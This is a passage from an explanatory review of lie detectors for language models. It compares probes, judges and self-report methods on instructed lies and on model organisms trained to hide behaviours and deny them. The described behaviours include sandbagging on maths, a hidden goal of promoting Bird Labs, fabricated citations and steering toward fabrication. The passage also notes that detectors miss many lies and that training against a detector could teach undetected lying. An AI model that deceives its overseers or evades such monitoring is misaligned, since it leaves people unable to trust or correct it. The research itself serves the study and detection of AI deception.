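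Another detector asks the model questions that have nothing to do with the suspicious statement. Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed it in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). In Cooney and colleagues' version, the model answers 50 fixed yes/no questions, and a classifier computes

score = b + Σ wᵢ mᵢ,

where mᵢ is the margin between yes and no on question i, and the classifier learns the weights wᵢ and the constant b. This needs no access to activations, and the investigator doesn't have to know whether the statement was true. But the questions don't mention the statement, so the classifier can only pick up a general change in how the model answers, such as a deceptive role that it keeps playing. That too is a correlate.

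A second language model, acting as a judge, can look for contradicted content more directly by comparing what the first model wrote in its chain of thought with what it then told the user. The judge can't make this comparison if the first model doesn't write its belief down.

The simplest detector asks the model "Did you lie?" and uses either its answer or the margin between yes and no. Cooney and colleagues also trained a Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activations at the token where the model answers this question. For the training data, they asked a model which country a famous city is in, and instructed it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then insist it hadn't. Because the model answers no after some of its lies, the probe can't rely on the answer alone. The probe targets contradicted content, but every lie in its training data also followed an instruction to lie.

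| Detector | Kind of measure | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Internal | A correlate: the instruction to deceive |
| Unrelated questions | Output | A correlate: a general change in how the model answers |
| Reasoning judge | Output | Contradicted content, if the reasoning states the belief |
| "Did you lie?" | Output, or internal if a probe reads the answer | Contradicted content, if the model can tell that it lied |

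A probe meant to detect lies may instead detect something correlated with lying, such as the instruction the model received. In one control, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted replies that stated no value, so they didn't differ in whether they were lies. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. A fair test therefore has to vary the instruction separately from whether the reply is a lie.

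| | The reply is a lie | The reply is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **The prompt asks for a lie** | Both kinds of detector raise an alarm | Only an instruction detector does |
| **The prompt doesn't ask for one** | Only a lie detector does | Neither does |

Many training sets contain only lies the model was instructed to tell and honest replies it gave without that instruction. On these sets, a detector of lies and a detector of the instruction would agree. EleutherAI built a probe from replies to prompts that all instructed the model to lie, comparing those in which it obeyed with those in which it stayed honest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes another way to remove the instruction as a clue. Cundy and Gleave trained a detector on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts.

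### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on lies that a prompt asked for and lies that a model had learned in training. For the prompted lies, they took trivia questions that each model answered correctly when asked neutrally and added one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying, through pressure, role-play or plain instruction. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

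For the trained lies, the researchers made 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. The organisms were made from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B and had seven kinds of hidden behaviour between them. Some invented academic citations, for example, and others did badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages. All denied the behaviour when asked. To make each organism, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) and collected the model's replies. They then had another model tidy up the replies and trained the original model on them without the prompt.

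A model organism that denies its behaviour is lying only if it believes it behaves that way. It might instead have learned the denial as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For their new organisms, they therefore kept only replies in which the reasoning stated the belief. They also tested two of the behaviours on tasks that called for the belief without mentioning it. For example, an organism that believed its user was a woman chose the feminine "allée" when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. Organisms with beliefs about the user's gender used them in 60 per cent of such tasks when built on Qwen 3.5, and in 78 per cent when built on Qwen 3.6.

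The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

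The Did-You-Lie probe kept some of its ability and the Apollo probe lost nearly all of it, as measured by balanced accuracy. But the two probes have the same AUC on trained lies, so they ranked the replies about equally well, and the difference comes mostly from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1 per cent of replies to ordinary requests, and the Apollo probe's threshold evidently suited the organisms badly. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Under the same assumption, the unrelated questions could reach only about 0.59.

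The detectors also failed for different reasons. When a model was told in a system prompt, rather than trained, to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still scored about 0.5, so they couldn't detect this kind of lie in either case. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so training probably caused its lower score on the trained one.

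The reasoning judge looks for reasoning that reveals the model's belief. It scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had kept only replies that contained such reasoning. On prompted lies, the judge scored 0.97 for Qwen 3.5 27B and only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers.

### Proving that the model believes otherwise

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know to be lies. They must therefore first establish that the model believes those statements are false, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this a circularity, because the test can include only lies that some method has already exposed in some setting.

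Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. Researchers who verify beliefs by reading the reasoning will test the judge on only those 60. If it catches 54, its score is 90 per cent, but it has caught only 54 per cent of all the lies. The other 40 may also be harder for other detectors to catch, so leaving them out could inflate probes' scores too.

Later work on the same organisms shows that this problem is hard to avoid. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations. In nearly all of them, the text itself shows whether the last statement is false. Their strongest design reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. Its median AUC on the seven kinds of organism was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The two studies used different questions and honest examples, so the new design and data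 may not explain the whole gain.

The probe did badly on the organism that underperforms in maths, with an AUC of only 0.63 when it read the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?" without the reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the organism doesn't believe it has the goal in that context, in which case its denials aren't lies and the labels are wrong. When they put an example of its behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. The example may have made the organism aware of its goal, but it also contradicted the denial, and the probe had learned to detect that kind of contradiction. If researchers can blame the labels whenever a detector scores badly, no result can count against the detector.

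Hollinsworth and colleagues' best control avoids part of the problem. They trained a model to recommend an invented company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt marked the user as a business customer, and to behave normally when it marked the user as a free customer. The model denied having this goal to both groups, so the same denial was a lie to business customers and true for free customers. At a threshold that flagged no more than 2 per cent of honest answers to business customers, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 2 per cent of the true ones. Neither prompt told the model to lie, and the wording of the denial didn't reveal whether it was true. Still, the true denials tended to score higher than honest answers about other goals (AUC 0.745), so the probe was responding to something besides lying.

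Most of this could be detected from the models' output scores, without an internal measure, even though the models denied their goals in words. Across these eight organisms, the probe's median AUC on the follow-up question was 0.91. The margin between the model's output scores for admitting and denying that it had lied also had a median AUC of 0.91. Self-reports are less useful from a model like Llama 3.3 70B, which confesses to goals it doesn't have.

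### Lies of a new kind

Lie detectors in use have to work on lies unlike those in their training data. In August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, with lies from 12 settings, including false statements under pressure, deliberately bad chess and agreement with a user's mistake. They used half of the kinds of lie to train Google's Gemma 3 models to report whether they had just lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the model without this training. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked.

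They offer three explanations. The first is that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answers. In one setting, examples taught the model that a star marks the right option. It then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it from the content of the question. If the computation that writes the justification has no information about the star's effect, the justification is an unsupported statement, like P.S.'s explanation of the shovel, and training can't teach the model to report the real cause.

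In support, Hopkins and colleagues found that models judged a transcript more accurately when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had lied. The researchers acknowledge that this also fits a model that stays in character when addressed directly, and they didn't examine activations. The first explanation would be wrong for that setting if a probe could recover the star's influence while the model wrote its justification, and removing that information changed the justification.

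The second explanation is that some of the supposed lies are reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer may agree with a user without representing the new answer as false. The third is that the prompt may change what the model believes, so that a model playing a press officer represents the company's account as true. Both explanations apply Smith and colleagues' objections to the labels. Rechecking with GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels in Hopkins and colleagues' data.

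Under any of the three, a detector could do well in training by learning what each setting looks like, and the transfer results fit this. Training on denials of one ability helped to detect deliberately bad chess, where the model also pretends to be unable to do something, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

Probes give a similar result on Liars' Bench. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained probes on the benchmark's instructed lies, using four models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Probes trained with the most data and the most layers had an average AUC of 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds of lie. Classifiers that saw only the text of the question and reply reached 0.78 to 0.91 on instructed lies, depending on the model. More training examples slightly lowered the probes' average score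 on the other kinds, as we would expect if the probes were learning more about the instruction.

The worst results came from questions where a user's harmful purpose led the model to choose a wrong answer. The AUC there was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Some of the labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model recheck this part of Liars' Bench for Llama, and it disputed 34 per cent of the labels on lies and 13 per cent of those on honest replies. If every disputed label were wrong, 66 per cent of the "lies" and 13 per cent of the "honest" replies would be real lies, and even a perfect detector would score only

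AUC = 0.5 + (0.66 − 0.13) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.77.

That could explain part of the drop, but not a score of 0.49.

A probe can also systematically rate lies as more honest than the truth. After the contest, EleutherAI reran five of its linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets. Each did very well on at least one dataset but made this error on another, scoring below chance. An investigator with only unlabelled conversations couldn't tell whether a probe's ratings were reversed.

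### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most training data for lie detectors consists of instructed lies, so it matters whether these resemble lies a model tells without being instructed to. Luikham's *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (September 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the spontaneous cases, the model had a fact and an incentive to hide it, but no instruction to deceive. Another language model judged which replies were deceptive.

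| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.89 |

Luikham concludes that probes transfer better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way. But both probes were less accurate on spontaneous deception, and the asymmetry is small when each is compared with a probe trained on the kind of deception being tested. The transferred probe kept 98 per cent of that probe's accuracy in one direction and 96 per cent in the other.

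The difference was much larger when probes had to sort replies into fabrication (contradicting content), omission (leaving it unsaid) and honesty. Probes trained on spontaneous deception identified 100 per cent of instructed fabrications and 92 per cent of instructed omissions. Probes trained on instructed deception identified only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions.

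For steering, Luikham reports the opposite asymmetry. Adding the direction for instructed fabrication to spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication rating from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the direction for spontaneous fabrication raised it to 46. But for omission, the spontaneous direction scored higher, 88 to 76. The steering directions came from the end of the prompt, while the best probes mostly used tokens from the reply. These results come from one model, and they don't establish a double dissociation between detecting deception and causing it, because the method and the tokens changed along with the measure.

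### Judges that use their own knowledge

A judge can detect some lies without any information about the model that told them. EleutherAI's entry in the July contest had a small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, answer the user's question itself before checking the suspect model's reply. This reached an average AUC of 0.926 on the contest's validation data. Adding signals from the suspect model's internals raised it only to 0.945.

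To see where the judge's information came from, the EleutherAI team collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired all 120 with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was false for the first group and true for the second, but the judges couldn't tell the groups apart by its wording. Three judges still separated them with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Qwen 3.5 9B's own ability to answer each question was a better predictor, with an AUC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so whether one can answer a question is a fair guide to whether another can.

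This works for trivia, but it would help little with a hidden goal that only the suspect model has, or with a fact that is available to the suspect but not to the judge.

### How many alarms are true

Researchers usually test detectors on data in which about half the statements are lies. In use, lies may be rare, and then most alarms can be false even if the detector is fairly accurate. Take a balanced accuracy of 0.84, the Apollo probe's median on prompted lies in one of Cooney and colleagues' comparisons. Assume that the two error rates are equal, so that it catches 84 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of honest statements. If one statement in 100 is a lie, then 10,000 statements give these results:

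| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Honest statements | 1,584 | 8,316 | 9,900 |
| All | 1,668 | 8,332 | 10,000 |

Only 84 of the 1,668 alarms, about 5 per cent, are correct. In a test where half the statements were lies, 84 per cent of the alarms would have been correct.

A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more lies. At the threshold for a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught a median of 40 per cent of the organisms' lies. Among the same 10,000 statements, that would mean 40 true alarms and 198 false ones, so 17 per cent of the alarms would be correct. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for false claims by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979. It caught 57 per cent of the deceptive runs when the limit on false alarms was 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 19 per cent when the limit was 1 per cent.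 An agent's run also has many turns, and each one can raise a false alarm. If each of 20 honest turns has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, about 18 per cent of honest runs will raise at least one.

Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies in a role-play test at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. When they followed the paper's method, the figure fell to 73.2 per cent.

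Tools that translate activity into text have the same difficulty. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its median AUC on the eight organisms was 0.94, slightly above their probe's. But at the 2 per cent threshold, it caught 99 per cent of the lies about Bird Labs and only 6 per cent of those from the maths organism. In Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence, although the company already builds monitors on them.

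Some uses of a lie detector rely on the absence of an alarm as evidence that a model is honest. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope for lie detectors from a weak one. The strong hope is that they could support claims about a model's beliefs, such as that it doesn't believe it has goal G, with at least 95 per cent confidence. Even then, the model could have the goal without being aware of it. The weak hope is that they could help auditors when combined with other evidence. Suppose a model denies having goal G and the detector raises no alarm. With error rates of 16 per cent, this result multiplies the odds that the model is lying by 0.16/0.84, or about 0.19. The investigator can then be 95 per cent confident that the model isn't lying only if they already put the chance of a lie below about 22 per cent. With the Did-You-Lie probe's score of 0.65 on trained lies, that initial chance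 would have to be below about 9 per cent. Training a model against a detector could also teach it to keep lying without being detected.

The weak hope is much easier to meet. In the example with 10,000 statements, an auditor who reads only the flagged ones will find about five times as many lies per hour as one who picks statements at random, if the detector still works on the kind of lie the model tells.
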